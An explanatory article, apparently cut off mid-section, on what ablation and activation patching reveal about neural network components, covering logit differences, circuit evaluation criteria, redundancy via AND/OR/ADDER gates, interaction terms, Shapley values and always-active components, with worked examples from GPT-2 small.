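# What ablation and perturbation can and cannot show about the components of a neural network

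## How ablation and activation patching work

Researchers use ablation to find out what a component of a neural network does. They disable the component and measure how the network's output changes. A component is any part of the network that a researcher can alter on its own, such as a neuron, a layer, a piece of a weight matrix, or a direction in the space of activations (the numbers the network computes between input and output). In activation patching, a related method, the researcher replaces what the component computed on one input with what it computed on another. Both methods belong to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain a trained network's behaviour by the computations inside it.

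Neuroscientists reasoned in this way long before artificial networks existed. If a lesion, meaning damage to a region of the brain, impairs some behaviour, they assume that the region helps to produce that behaviour. Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018), in *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, note that technical constraints make it hard to silence a single neuron in a living brain, whereas in an artificial network an experimenter can silence any neuron and record the activity of all the others. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, formalise this inference. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model counts as a correct simplification of a complicated one, and ablation is a special case of it. The simple model for an ablation has three variables: the input, a switch and the output. When the switch is 0, the output is whatever the network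 would normally produce, and when it is 1, the output is some specified degraded behaviour. The simplification is correct if ablating the component produces that degraded behaviour. The simple model does not represent what the component computes, so, as Geiger and colleagues observe, an ablation study can determine whether a network uses a concept but not how it does so.

### Transformers and the logit difference

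Most of the experiments concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the transformer in a form that suits ablation. The model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Each layer has several attention heads, which work in parallel to move information from the streams of earlier tokens into the stream of the current one. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a block of neurons that takes the stream at one position as input and adds its output to the stream at the same position. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the total into logits, one number for each token in the vocabulary. The higher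 a token's logit relative to the others, the more probability the model gives it of being the next token.

Because the stream is a sum, removing a head or an MLP means subtracting a vector from it. Every later component then reads the altered sum and may add something different.

Researchers also need a single number that measures the output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each, completes sentences that name two people and then repeat one of the names, such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The paper used the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name (Mary) minus the logit of the wrong one (John). The difference averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them. A difference of 3.56 means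 that the model gives the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, trust the logit difference more than other measures, mainly because logits are close to a sum of what the components contribute. Probabilities don't add up this way, since adding 2 to a logit can raise a token's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. But damage that only flattens the model's predictions lowers the logit of a strongly favoured wrong answer, which looks like an improvement in the logit difference, so it helps to check the logits of the right and wrong answers separately.

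### What goes in the component's place

M(x) is the network's output on input x, h(x) is the value of component h on that input, and M(x; h = a) is the output when a researcher runs the network on x but sets h to a. The components downstream of h then run as usual on the altered value. The marginal effect is the change in the chosen measure between M(x) and M(x; h = a), with nothing else altered. The methods differ in the choice of a. In the table, X′ is a random input from the reference distribution (the set of inputs that supplies replacement values), and E is the average over that distribution.

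| Intervention | Altered network | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | M(x; h = 0) | What if the component adds nothing? |
| Mean ablation | M(x; h = E[h(X′)]) | What if it adds its average, the same on every input? |
| Resample ablation | M(x; h = h(X′)) | What if it carries information about some other input? |
| Optimal ablation | M(x; h = a*) | How well could the network do with no information about x from this component? |
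| Activation patching | M(x; h = h(x′)), with x′ chosen by the researcher | Does the component carry the difference between x and x′? |

Zero ablation is the simplest method, but zero may not be a neutral value. Later components may rely on the average output of h as a constant offset, which Wang and colleagues suspected when zero ablation gave them noisy results. Mean and resample ablation partly avoid this problem. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) point out in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that these two methods delete only the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve whatever is constant in it.

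What an ablation tests therefore depends on the reference distribution. Each of the original sentences contained two names, one of them repeated, but Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names. Had they averaged over the original sentences, the replacement value would still have carried the information that a name was repeated, which the model needs to find the answer. They also averaged within each sentence template to preserve the grammatical role of each position.

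Optimal ablation comes from Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. Its replacement value is the constant that harms the model least:

a* = arg minₐ E[ L( M(X; h = a), M(X) ) ]

Here L measures how far the altered output is from the intact one, and X ranges over the task's inputs. Li and Janson prove that no replacement chosen independently of the input can give a lower expected loss than a*. Such a replacement, if random, is a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of the constants' expected losses, which cannot be lower than the smallest of them. In practice they find a* by gradient descent, starting from the mean. The choice among these values can change a result a great deal.

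In activation patching, by contrast, the researcher picks an x′ that differs from x in only one respect. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching in values from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while patching in values from an Italian translation of the original prompt locates those that deal with its language. A component whose value is the same on both prompts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

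Patching can go in either direction between a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which is an altered version of the clean one. Noising puts corrupted activations into a clean run to see what breaks the behaviour. Denoising puts clean activations into a corrupted run to see what restores it.

### An example by hand

A simple example is a network of three components, P, Q and R, whose outputs add up to the logit difference between Mary and John. The correct answer is Mary on the clean prompt and John on the corrupted one.

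| | P | Q | R | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | +6 | +1 | −3 | +4 |
| Corrupted prompt | −4 | +1 | +2 | −1 |
| Mean of the two | +1 | +1 | −0.5 | +1.5 |

Altering one component at a time gives the following logit differences, with the marginal effect in brackets. The first three rows start from the clean run, where the logit difference is +4, and the last starts from the corrupted run, where it is −1.

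| | P | Q | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | −2 (−6) | +3 (−1) | +7 (+3) |
| Mean ablation | −1 (−5) | +4 (0) | +6.5 (+2.5) |
| Noising | −6 (−10) | +4 (0) | +9 (+5) |
| Denoising | +9 (+10) | −1 (0) | −6 (−5) |

P contributes most of the answer by any of these measures, and R works against it, so removing R improves the score. Whether Q matters depends on the question. It adds 1 to the clean total whatever the prompt, so zero ablation shows an effect, while the other three interventions show none.

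For resample and optimal ablation, let the two prompts be equally likely and let the loss be the squared change in the logit difference. Replacing P with a constant a then gives an average loss of [(a − 6)² + (a + 4)²] / 2. This is 26 at a = 0 and lowest at a = 1, where it is 25. Resampling gives an average loss of 50, because half the time it draws the value P already had, for a loss of 0, and half the time it draws the other value, for a loss of 100. The optimal constant equals the mean here only because the network is a plain sum and the loss is a square. In a real network, later components respond non-linearly, so the optimal constant can be far from the mean.

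Suppose instead that R reads P rather than the prompt, and always outputs minus half of P's value. Every number in the first table stays the same, so watching the two networks run would not distinguish them, but ablation does. If a researcher sets P to zero on the clean prompt, R also outputs zero and the sum is +1, a change of −3 where it was −6 before. This is the total effect of the ablation, with everything downstream free to change. The direct effect is the change when the researcher holds R at its old value of −3, and it is still −6. The indirect effect, which runs through R, is the difference, +3. (In networks where the two routes interact, direct and indirect effects need not add up to the total.) A marginal effect, as defined above, is always a total effect. To measure direct effects in GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues devised path patching, which changes a component's value only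 along chosen connections. R's response here is part of the network's normal working, but language models also respond to damage in ways that nobody designed.

In the purely additive version, noising and denoising have equal and opposite effects. In general they do not, and Heimersheim and Nanda show why with an invented circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the logit of "Prize". The corrupted prompts are random words. Noising the head, the neuron or either word's vector breaks the behaviour, but only denoising the neuron restores it. Denoising the head doesn't help because the word "Peace" is still missing. Denoising the neuron works because a late component's clean value already reflects all the earlier components that feed it. A researcher who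 forgot this might conclude that the neuron produces the behaviour alone.

### Circuits and how to test them

A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims produces a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues describe a circuit of 26 attention heads in seven classes. In outline, some heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from that name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. To run a circuit C on its own, they mean-ablate every head outside it. Let F(C) be the resulting average logit difference, F(M) the average logit difference of the whole model, and C∖K the circuit without the components in K. They then judge a circuit by three criteria.

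A circuit is faithful if it does about as well as the full model, meaning that |F(M) − F(C)| is small, where F(M) and F(C) are the logit differences of the model and the circuit. For one circuit the gap was 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's logit difference of 3.56. Other researchers report faithfulness as a ratio. Miller and colleagues divide the circuit's logit difference by the model's. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) also uses a ratio, but first measures the score with everything ablated and subtracts it from both the circuit's score and the model's.

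The test can mislead because a circuit may score well by leaving out components that oppose the right answer, as R does in the example. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026), the intact model had a margin of +0.55 on one of two kinds of label. A set of 79 heads had a margin 0.28 lower, and an enlarged set of 189 heads had a margin 0.89 higher. Judged by the absolute difference from the intact model, the larger set is much less faithful than the smaller one, although it performs the task better than the model does.

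Completeness requires that the circuit contain everything the model uses. If a model runs two identical sub-circuits side by side and either would suffice, one of them alone is perfectly faithful but incomplete. Wang and colleagues therefore test completeness by ablating the same components in the circuit C and the model M and comparing the results. For every subset K of the circuit, |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small. There are too many subsets to try them all. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small differences, but a search that built K up head by head to make the difference large found one of 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the circuit failed this hardest version of the test. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later defined completeness differently, calling a circuit complete if ablating it does as much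 damage as ablating the whole model.

Minimality requires every component of the circuit to contribute. For each component v, there should be some set K of other components such that removing v after K has a large effect, measured by |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)|. Every head in the circuit passed by changing the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, which is a low threshold. A circuit whose components each pass this test may still not be the smallest possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four notions of minimality and notes that a circuit may break when any single component is removed but still work when several are removed together. This would happen with two components that cancel each other out.

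### Necessary, sufficient, or performing a function

People draw three different conclusions from these experiments, and each needs its own evidence.

Ablation and noising directly test whether a component is necessary. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary, at least on these prompts and with this replacement value. Intact behaviour is much weaker evidence that the component is unnecessary, since a component can matter even if removing it has no visible effect.

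Patching is also used to argue that a component or circuit is sufficient for a behaviour, a term that covers a weaker and a stronger claim. Denoising supports the weaker one, that restoring a clean value in a corrupted run is enough to restore the behaviour while the rest of the network, which may contribute substantially, keeps running. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reserves the term for the stronger claim, that the circuit reproduces the behaviour when everything outside it carries corrupted activations. Miller and colleagues explain that when a researcher restores the circuit's components in a corrupted run, the clean signal can still travel along connections that are not in the circuit, which it cannot do if the researcher instead corrupts everything outside the circuit in a clean run.

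Neither ablation nor patching results establish the most ambitious conclusion, that a component performs a specific function such as copying names. Using path patching, Wang and colleagues found that three heads in the last layers of GPT-2 small push the output towards the right name. They needed other measurements to justify calling these "Name Mover Heads". They showed that the heads attend mostly to the right name, and that the more a head attends to a name, the more it raises that name's logit. They also passed each name's vector through each head's weights, as if the head were attending to nothing else, and checked which tokens ranked highest. The input name was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

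Interventions can test a claim about function if the claim is specific enough to predict which activations can be swapped without changing the behaviour. Causal scrubbing, a method from 2022, replaces activations with those from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If the hypothesis is correct, the behaviour should persist. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) asks for evidence that patching restores the behaviour, that ablation destroys it, that a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and that the effect carries over to examples not used to find the circuit.

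## Why removing one component at a time misses redundant and interacting ones

A component can matter even when removing it has no visible effect. Perfect measurement would not change this, because the limit comes from what the experiment tests. Ablation rests on the counterfactual theory of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalised in 1973. In this theory, an event E causally depends on an event C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred had C not occurred. A researcher who removes a component and watches the output is testing the second condition. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability research has inherited two old problems with the theory, overdetermination and non-transitivity.

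### Redundant causes and broken chains

In overdetermination, an effect has several causes, each sufficient on its own. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have shattered the bottle, so by Lewis's test the shattering depends on neither. In Mueller's neural network version, two neurons feed a third whose activation plateaus, and either neuron alone brings it close to the plateau. Removing one therefore changes little, and a search that tests neurons one by one discards both. In a related case, preemption, one cause keeps the other from acting by acting first. For example, backup heads in language models do more once another head is removed.

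Mueller conceded in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. The effects of components with similar roles usually add up, in which case removing any one of them has a visible effect.

This helps only if the researcher keeps a graded measure. Suppose two components each add 2 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1. The intact model scores +3, and removing either component leaves +1. The model still prefers the right answer, so its accuracy is unchanged and both components look dispensable. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, constructs additive models in which patching any single component flips the decision but ablating any single one does not. Circuit searches also discard graded information when they keep only the components whose effects exceed some threshold. Researchers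 can't assume that the components they miss are random, because networks may encode some kinds of phenomena more redundantly than others, as Mueller points out.

The second difficulty is that counterfactual dependence is not transitive. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival does not depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. The same can happen in a network if component A subtracts 2 from the logit difference and component B, which reads A's output, adds 2 whenever A is active. Ablating B lowers the logit difference by 2, but ablating A leaves it unchanged, because A's direct effect and its indirect effect through B cancel.

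If the output depends on B and B depends on A, the output must also depend on A when every path from A to the output runs through B and A can put B into any of its states. Mueller thinks few neurons or heads are bottlenecks of this kind. The whole residual stream is one, but it is too coarse a unit to interpret.

The problem appeared in a study of how Pythia 70M, a small language model, continues numbered lists. The published circuit contained a layer 3 feature (a direction in activation space that responds to something recognisable) that promotes the next item in a sequence. Nothing in the circuit led into this feature, because the search had measured effects only on the final output. Mueller reran the search, measuring effects on the feature's activation instead, and found a chain of earlier features. Features for particular numbers in layer 0 feed features for sequences of numbers in layer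 1, which feed features for increasing sequences in layer 2. The search also returned features for numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample of text more than counting. Keeping every local dependence would soon make the graph unreadable, so Mueller recommends keeping only some.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Heimersheim and Nanda used two logic gates to explain why noising and denoising can give different results. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, added a third gate, the ADDER, and worked out what each kind of search can find. Their toy transformer has two heads, A and B, whose outputs add up to x, and a function that turns x into the network's output. Each head outputs 0 when corrupted and 1 when clean, except in the ADDER, where B outputs 1.5 when clean.

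| Gate | Output | Both clean | Only A clean | Only B clean | Neither clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | max(0, x − 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 − max(0, 1 − x) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| ADDER | max(0, x) | 2.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 0 |

Noising or denoising the heads changes the output as follows.

| Gate | Noise A | Noise B | Noise both | Denoise A | Denoise B | Denoise both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
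| AND | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| OR | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| ADDER | −1 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1 | +1.5 | +2.5 |

Noising one head in the OR gate has no effect because the other is still clean, and denoising one head in the AND gate has no effect because the other is still corrupted. Chen and colleagues conclude that both methods recover complete ADDER gates, but only noising recovers complete AND gates and only denoising recovers complete OR gates.

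A noising search doesn't return the complete OR gate, and what it returns instead depends on the algorithm. If a greedy search removes head A first, the output doesn't change, so the search deletes A permanently. Removing head B would then destroy the output, so the search keeps B. If it had started with B, it would have kept A. A method that estimates each head's effect with everything else intact returns neither head. A third kind of method learns which connections to keep by optimising to match the model with as few as possible. It keeps one head, and which one depends on the optimisation's starting values.

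Circuits found by noising should therefore vary from run to run. Chen and colleagues tested this in GPT-2 small by extracting 30 circuits of 5,000 connections with different random seeds, on the task of completing sentences with the right name. Circuits found by noising alone differed from one another by more connections than circuits found by noising and denoising together, on average 127 more with the greedy method and about 510 more with learned selection. The circuits found by noising alone can all be faithful even though they are incomplete.

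Running both noising and denoising also lets researchers roughly sort connections by how they interact. Chen and colleagues classify a connection as part of an AND gate if only noising finds it, an OR gate if only denoising finds it, and an ADDER if both do. To check the labels in GPT-2 small, they removed one or two connections into the same component. For AND gates, one removal did about as much damage as two. For OR gates, a single removal did little, and for ADDERs, two did much more damage than one. The inputs to an OR gate nearly always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had put in the same class, and the inputs to an AND gate from heads in different classes. This is better evidence of redundancy in a language model than Mueller had in 2024, but the sorting is fragile. If one search keeps many more connections than the other, ADDER connections are mislabeled. Chen and colleagues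 avoided this by assuming that both searches should return the same number of connections.

Noising and denoising components one at a time can both miss important components when gates feed into other gates. Chen and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that each gate acts directly on the output. Suppose a network has four components and outputs 1 if A and B are both clean or C and D are both clean. Noising A changes nothing because C and D still suffice, and denoising A changes nothing because B is still corrupted. The same is true of B, C and D, so each component appears irrelevant when tested alone, although the four together produce the whole output. Noising A and C together would change the output to 0, and denoising A and B together would restore it to 1.

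### Interaction terms

Interaction terms measure how far single effects fail to predict joint ones. Let Δ(K) be the amount by which the output falls when a researcher removes the set of components K from the intact network. The interaction between A and B is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

I(A, B) = Δ(A, B) − Δ(A) − Δ(B)

The interaction is −1 for the AND gate, +1 for the OR gate and 0 for the ADDER. Since Δ(A, B) − Δ(B) is the effect of removing A after B is gone, the interaction is also how much the effect of removing A increases once B is absent. A positive value means that the two components overlap, and a negative value usually means that each depends on the other.

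*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) measured such interactions in GPT-2 small on prompts like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", where the model should favour endings above 32. The score was the average logit of the valid endings minus that of the others. Mean-ablating the layer 1 MLP lowered the score by 0.374, and mean-ablating the layer 2 MLP lowered it by 0.517, for a total of 0.891. Ablating both together lowered it by 1.107, so the interaction was +0.216, about a fifth of the joint effect. The two MLPs are partly redundant, but each has a clear effect of its own, as Mueller expected of language models. The layer 0 MLP interacted negatively with each of the next three MLPs, which fits an earlier account in which later MLPs rely on its output.

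Removing one component at a time can also exaggerate a component's importance. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives the example of a circuit that combines x₂ with two copies of x₁ by XOR, which outputs 1 if an odd number of its inputs are 1. The two copies cancel, so the circuit computes x₂. Removing either copy alone makes the output wrong whenever x₁ is 1, so each copy seems necessary, but removing both leaves the output correct on every input.

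### The cost of testing combinations

Testing pairs would expose the two-component gates, but not threefold redundancy. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of A, B and C is active, removing any one or two of them has no effect. Every pairwise interaction is zero, and only removing all three changes the output. Knowing one of the three in advance does not help much, because a researcher who removes A and then retests B and C one at a time still sees no effect. In general, a removal test detects k interchangeable components only if it removes all k.

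The number of tests grows quickly with the size of the set. For the 144 attention heads of GPT-2 small it is as follows.

| Heads removed together | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 4 | 17,178,876 |
| Any number | 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³ |

Each test also needs many prompts, so testing every triple of heads on 1,000 prompts would take 487 million runs. Neurons are finer units than heads, and GPT-2 small's 36,864 MLP neurons form about 680 million pairs.

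A greedy search needs far fewer tests but gives a weaker guarantee. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* analyses a search that passes over the circuit repeatedly, deleting whatever it can, until no single remaining component can be removed. The number of tests grows at most with the square of the number of components, and for 144 heads that square is about 20,000. But the search can stop with both useless copies of x₁ still in the XOR circuit, because deleting either one alone breaks the circuit.

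Neuroscientists face the same rapid growth in combinations when they switch sets of neurons on and off. Sharma and Srivastava (2020), in *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits*, proved that finding a circuit's vital neurons is PSPACE-hard even with a full description of the circuit. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but, most computer scientists believe, not always in a reasonable amount of time. The proof relies on the fact that even simulating these recurrent circuits is PSPACE-hard. Running a transformer once is easy, so the result does not directly apply to transformers, where the obstacle is the number of combinations.

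Researchers therefore choose which combinations to try. Wang and colleagues, for example, removed whole classes of attention heads. Some researchers remove a component already known to matter and then measure the importance of the rest again, and others search for large sets whose removal does the most damage.

### Shapley values

Another approach is to average over combinations. Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in the 1950s as a way to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players. For a network, imagine removing the components one after another until none is left, and recording how far the output falls at each step. A component's Shapley value is the average fall at its own step, taken over all the orders in which the removals could happen:

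φ(i) = Σ_K [ |K|! (n − |K| − 1)! / n! ] × [ Δ(K ∪ {i}) − Δ(K) ]

n is the number of components, |K| is the number of components in K, and the sum runs over every set K that does not contain i. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the components in K come before i.

In the OR gate, removing the first head leaves the score unchanged, and removing the second lowers it by 1. In the AND gate, removing the first head already lowers the score by 1, so removing the second has no further effect. Each head is removed first in half of the orders, so its average effect is ½ in both gates. The table compares the measures. For the XOR pair, the score is 1 if the output is correct and 0 if it is wrong, measured when x₁ is 1.

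| Structure | Effect of single removal | Pairwise interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A AND B | 1 each | −1 | ½ each |
| A OR B | 0 each | +1 | ½ each |
| ADDER | 1 and 1.5 | 0 | 1 and 1.5 |
| A OR B OR C | 0 each | 0 | ⅓ each |
| (A AND B) OR (C AND D) | 0 each | 0 or +1 | ¼ each |
| Cancelling pair in XOR | 1 each | −2 | 0 each |

Shapley values thus give credit to every member of a redundant set, including the four components that single interventions missed in both directions. The values always add up to the effect of removing all the components. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) lists this property as one of four axioms, and only the Shapley value satisfies all four.

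The drawback is that one score per component cannot describe how components interact. Two components get the same scores whether a behavior needs both of them (AND) or only one (OR), although removing one breaks the behavior only in the AND case. A component that helps in some combinations and hurts in others can score zero, as each component of the XOR pair does. Redundant components also split the credit, so ten interchangeable heads get a tenth each, and a threshold might exclude all ten.

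Computing Shapley values exactly requires testing every subset of components, which is practical only when there are few of them. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) applies the method to the three inputs of an attention head (its queries, keys and values), so there are only eight mixtures of clean and corrupted inputs to evaluate. For larger networks, *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* samples random orders of removal, which gives an unbiased estimate. Removing GPT-2 small's heads in one such order takes 144 runs per prompt. In the threefold OR gate, each component is the last of the three to be removed in a third of all orders, so without measurement noise a few dozen orders would probably reveal all three. However, most removals happen after dozens of other heads are already gone, and a head's contribution at that point may be a poor guide to what it does in the intact model.

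Measuring interactions only between pairs takes less computation but can miss redundancy among three or more components. For two components, each one's Shapley value is its single effect plus half their interaction. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) extends this formula to many heads by adding half of every pairwise term and ignoring larger groups, then prunes the heads with the lowest scores. It computes these terms from the entropy of attention patterns rather than from ablation. Applied to ablation effects, the same formula would give all three members of the threefold OR gate a score of zero.

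*MinShap* (2026), a framework for redundancy based on Shapley values, further assumes that if restoring a component has no effect, restoring it after other components have returned will also have no effect. The AND gate violates this assumption, since restoring A has no effect while B is missing but fully restores the output once B is back. *MinShap* acknowledges that strong redundancy, non-linear interactions or reorganisation under ablation may break the assumption.

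### The interaction inside a single patch

Interactions also affect experiments that alter only one component, because everything else in the network acts as its partner. Vaidyanathan and colleagues show this by comparing the two directions of patching. With x the clean prompt and x′ the corrupted one, define:

N(h) = M(x) − M(x; h = h(x′))

D(h) = M(x′; h = h(x)) − M(x′)

INT(h) = N(h) − D(h)

Let N be the effect of noising component h and D the effect of denoising it. The difference N − D, called INT, measures how much more h matters when the rest of the network is clean than when it is corrupted. Researchers have usually taken N to be the effect that flows through h alone. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that, under their definition of that effect, D measures it and N also includes INT.

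INT is 1 − 0 = +1 for a head in the AND gate and 0 − 1 = −1 for a head in the OR gate. These signs are the reverse of those of I(A, B). Both terms describe the same dependence, but INT measures how a head's effect changes when its partner is present, while I measures how it changes when the partner is removed.

The size of INT depends on the prompts as well as the network:

INT(h) = δₕᵀ H̄ δᵣ

δₕ is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, and δᵣ is the change in everything that reaches the residual stream around it. H̄ is the average curvature (the matrix of second derivatives) of the later computation. If the later layers act linearly, or if either change is zero, INT vanishes.

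The two directions therefore agree more closely when the prompts are similar. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small by each direction. When the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rank correlation was 0.996. On the task with two names, it was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it contained three unrelated names. With unrelated names in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model, it was only 0.15. The problem is mostly absent from transformers compiled from known programs, which researchers use to test circuit searches. In 99 of 129 such programs, INT was below 0.00001 for every component and input.

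The difference can be drastic for individual heads. The values are logit differences averaged over 1,000 prompt pairs, with three unrelated names in each corrupted prompt. Wang and colleagues assigned the roles.

| Head | Role | Denoising | Noising | INT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 9, head 9 | Copies the right name | +2.575 | +0.294 | −2.281 |
| Layer 9, head 6 | Copies the right name | +1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
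| Layer 5, head 5 | Helps to detect the repeated name | +0.020 | +1.082 | +1.062 |
| Layer 10, head 7 | Pushes towards the wrong name | −1.614 | −1.249 | +0.365 |

Head 6 in layer 9 ranks second of 144 by denoising but 142nd by noising, so a researcher who only noised would conclude that it harms the task. Head 5 in layer 5 ranks second by noising but nineteenth by denoising, because restoring its signal does not help in a run that lacks the other signals it works with. Using more similar prompts, with the names swapped, would remove most of the disagreement between the two rankings, but a noising search for the top 26 heads would then miss all four heads of the type that includes head 5 in layer 5.

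The interactions also distort tests on whole circuits. Resample-ablating the circuit's 26 heads lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating the other 118 heads lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact but raised it by about 1.08 when the circuit was ablated, so whether those heads seem to help the model depends on the state of the circuit.

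INT needs only one noising and one denoising run per head, plus the two unpatched runs, so it is a low-compute warning that a score depends on the state of the rest of the network. It does not identify which other components the score depends on, or how. INT is positive both for the heads that detect the repeated name and for the heads that push towards the wrong name, and it took joint ablations to distinguish how each group interacts with the heads that steer attention away from the repeated name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found a negative interaction in all 36 pairs of a detecting head and a steering head, meaning that each head mattered less without the other. All 8 pairs of an opposing head and a steering head had a positive interaction, and removing one of the steering heads halved the harm that each opposing head did. INT also gives no warning about the four components in (A AND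 B) OR (C AND D), for which noising and denoising both measure zero.

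## Components that are always active

An important component can score zero because it is redundant, or because its output never changes. If component h outputs the same value c on every input in an experiment, then patching, mean ablation and resample ablation all replace c with c, which leaves the output of any network unchanged. Optimal ablation can also choose c, so the lowest achievable loss is zero when loss is measured against the intact model's output. When loss is measured against the correct answers instead, some other constant may do even better than c, and the ablation then appears to improve the network. Zero ablation can still do great damage, because the later layers receive 0 when they have only ever received c.

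### Level and contrast

Khemais turns this difference into a theorem about additive models. The network gives one answer if a score s(x) is positive and another if it is negative:

s(x) = s₀(x) + Σᵢ βᵢ αᵢ(x)

Here αᵢ(x) is the output of component i on input x, βᵢ is how much one unit of that output changes the score, and s₀(x) is everything else, including any fixed offset. If the network is running on x, patching in the component's output from another input x′ changes the score by βᵢ[αᵢ(x′) − αᵢ(x)], and deleting the component changes it by −βᵢαᵢ(x). Both results follow by subtraction, because every other term stays the same. The effect of patching depends on how much the component's output differs between the two inputs, while the effect of deletion depends only on its output on x, and neither effect limits the size of the other.

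Deletion in this model corresponds to zero ablation. Mean ablation changes the score by −βᵢ[αᵢ(x) − E αᵢ(X′)], which contrasts x with the average input. Mean and resample ablation therefore belong with patching here, despite their names.

Khemais makes four assumptions: each component adds its output to the residual stream along a fixed direction, deleting some components leaves the rest of the computation unchanged, the decision depends on the sign of a linear function of the stream, and the components span only a few of the stream's dimensions. The proofs don't use the fourth. The second fails whenever a researcher removes an attention head and the MLP in the same layer reads the altered stream. In 39 ablations across five small transformers, Khemais found that the larger this interaction was, the worse the additive model predicted the damaged network's answers (rank correlation −0.83).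 So patching a constant has exactly zero effect in any network, but the theorem's figure for the damage done by deleting it is only as accurate as these assumptions.

### A constant that the answer depends on

A network might compute the readout a₁ + a₂ − 5 on two prompts, A and B. The component a₁ outputs 5 on both, while a₂ outputs +1 on A and −1 on B. The correct readout is positive for A and negative for B.

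| Intervention | Readout on A | Readout on B |
|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | −1 |
| Patch a₁ from the other prompt | +1 | −1 |
| Mean-ablate a₁ | +1 | −1 |
| Zero a₁ | −4 | −6 |
| Patch a₂ from the other prompt | −1 | +1 |
| Mean-ablate or zero a₂ | 0 | 0 |

Patching a₁ changes nothing, but zeroing it makes both readouts negative, so the network now gets A wrong. Its accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, even though all the information that distinguishes A from B is intact. The two readouts still differ by 2, and adding 5 back would restore both answers.

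Accuracy does not distinguish a lost constant from lost information, but if the network is close to additive, a researcher can tell them apart by reporting the average score of a pair of prompts and the gap between their scores. Khemais proves that, in the additive model, removing a component lowers the average by the component's average level and shrinks the gap by its contrast. Zeroing a₁ moves the average from 0 to −5 and leaves the gap at 2, while zeroing a₂ leaves the average at 0 and reduces the gap to 0.

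The example also shows that whether a component is indispensable depends on the rest of the network. The network needs a₁ only because of the −5. If both were removed, the readout would be a₂, which gives the right answer on both prompts. In a real network, the −5 might be a trained offset or the output of other components that counteract a₁.

Khemais found the opposite mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up values by their keys: a component showed a large contrast between conditions but seemed dispensable when deleted. A marker determined whether the network had to use the key as shown or first decode it with a fixed substitution. Patching the first layer's MLP output between the two formats flipped the top answer 85% of the time. When Khemais instead edited the MLP's weights, the network still answered 57% of the prompts in the receiving format correctly. The edit removed only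 directions in which the two formats differed, so, like any deletion chosen this way, it would have left intact any constant output outside those directions.

### Three ways to be always active

"Always active" covers three situations, which need different explanations.

If a component's output is the same on every input, it acts as a bias, like b in y = Wx + b. The output then carries no information about the input, though later layers may depend on that output.

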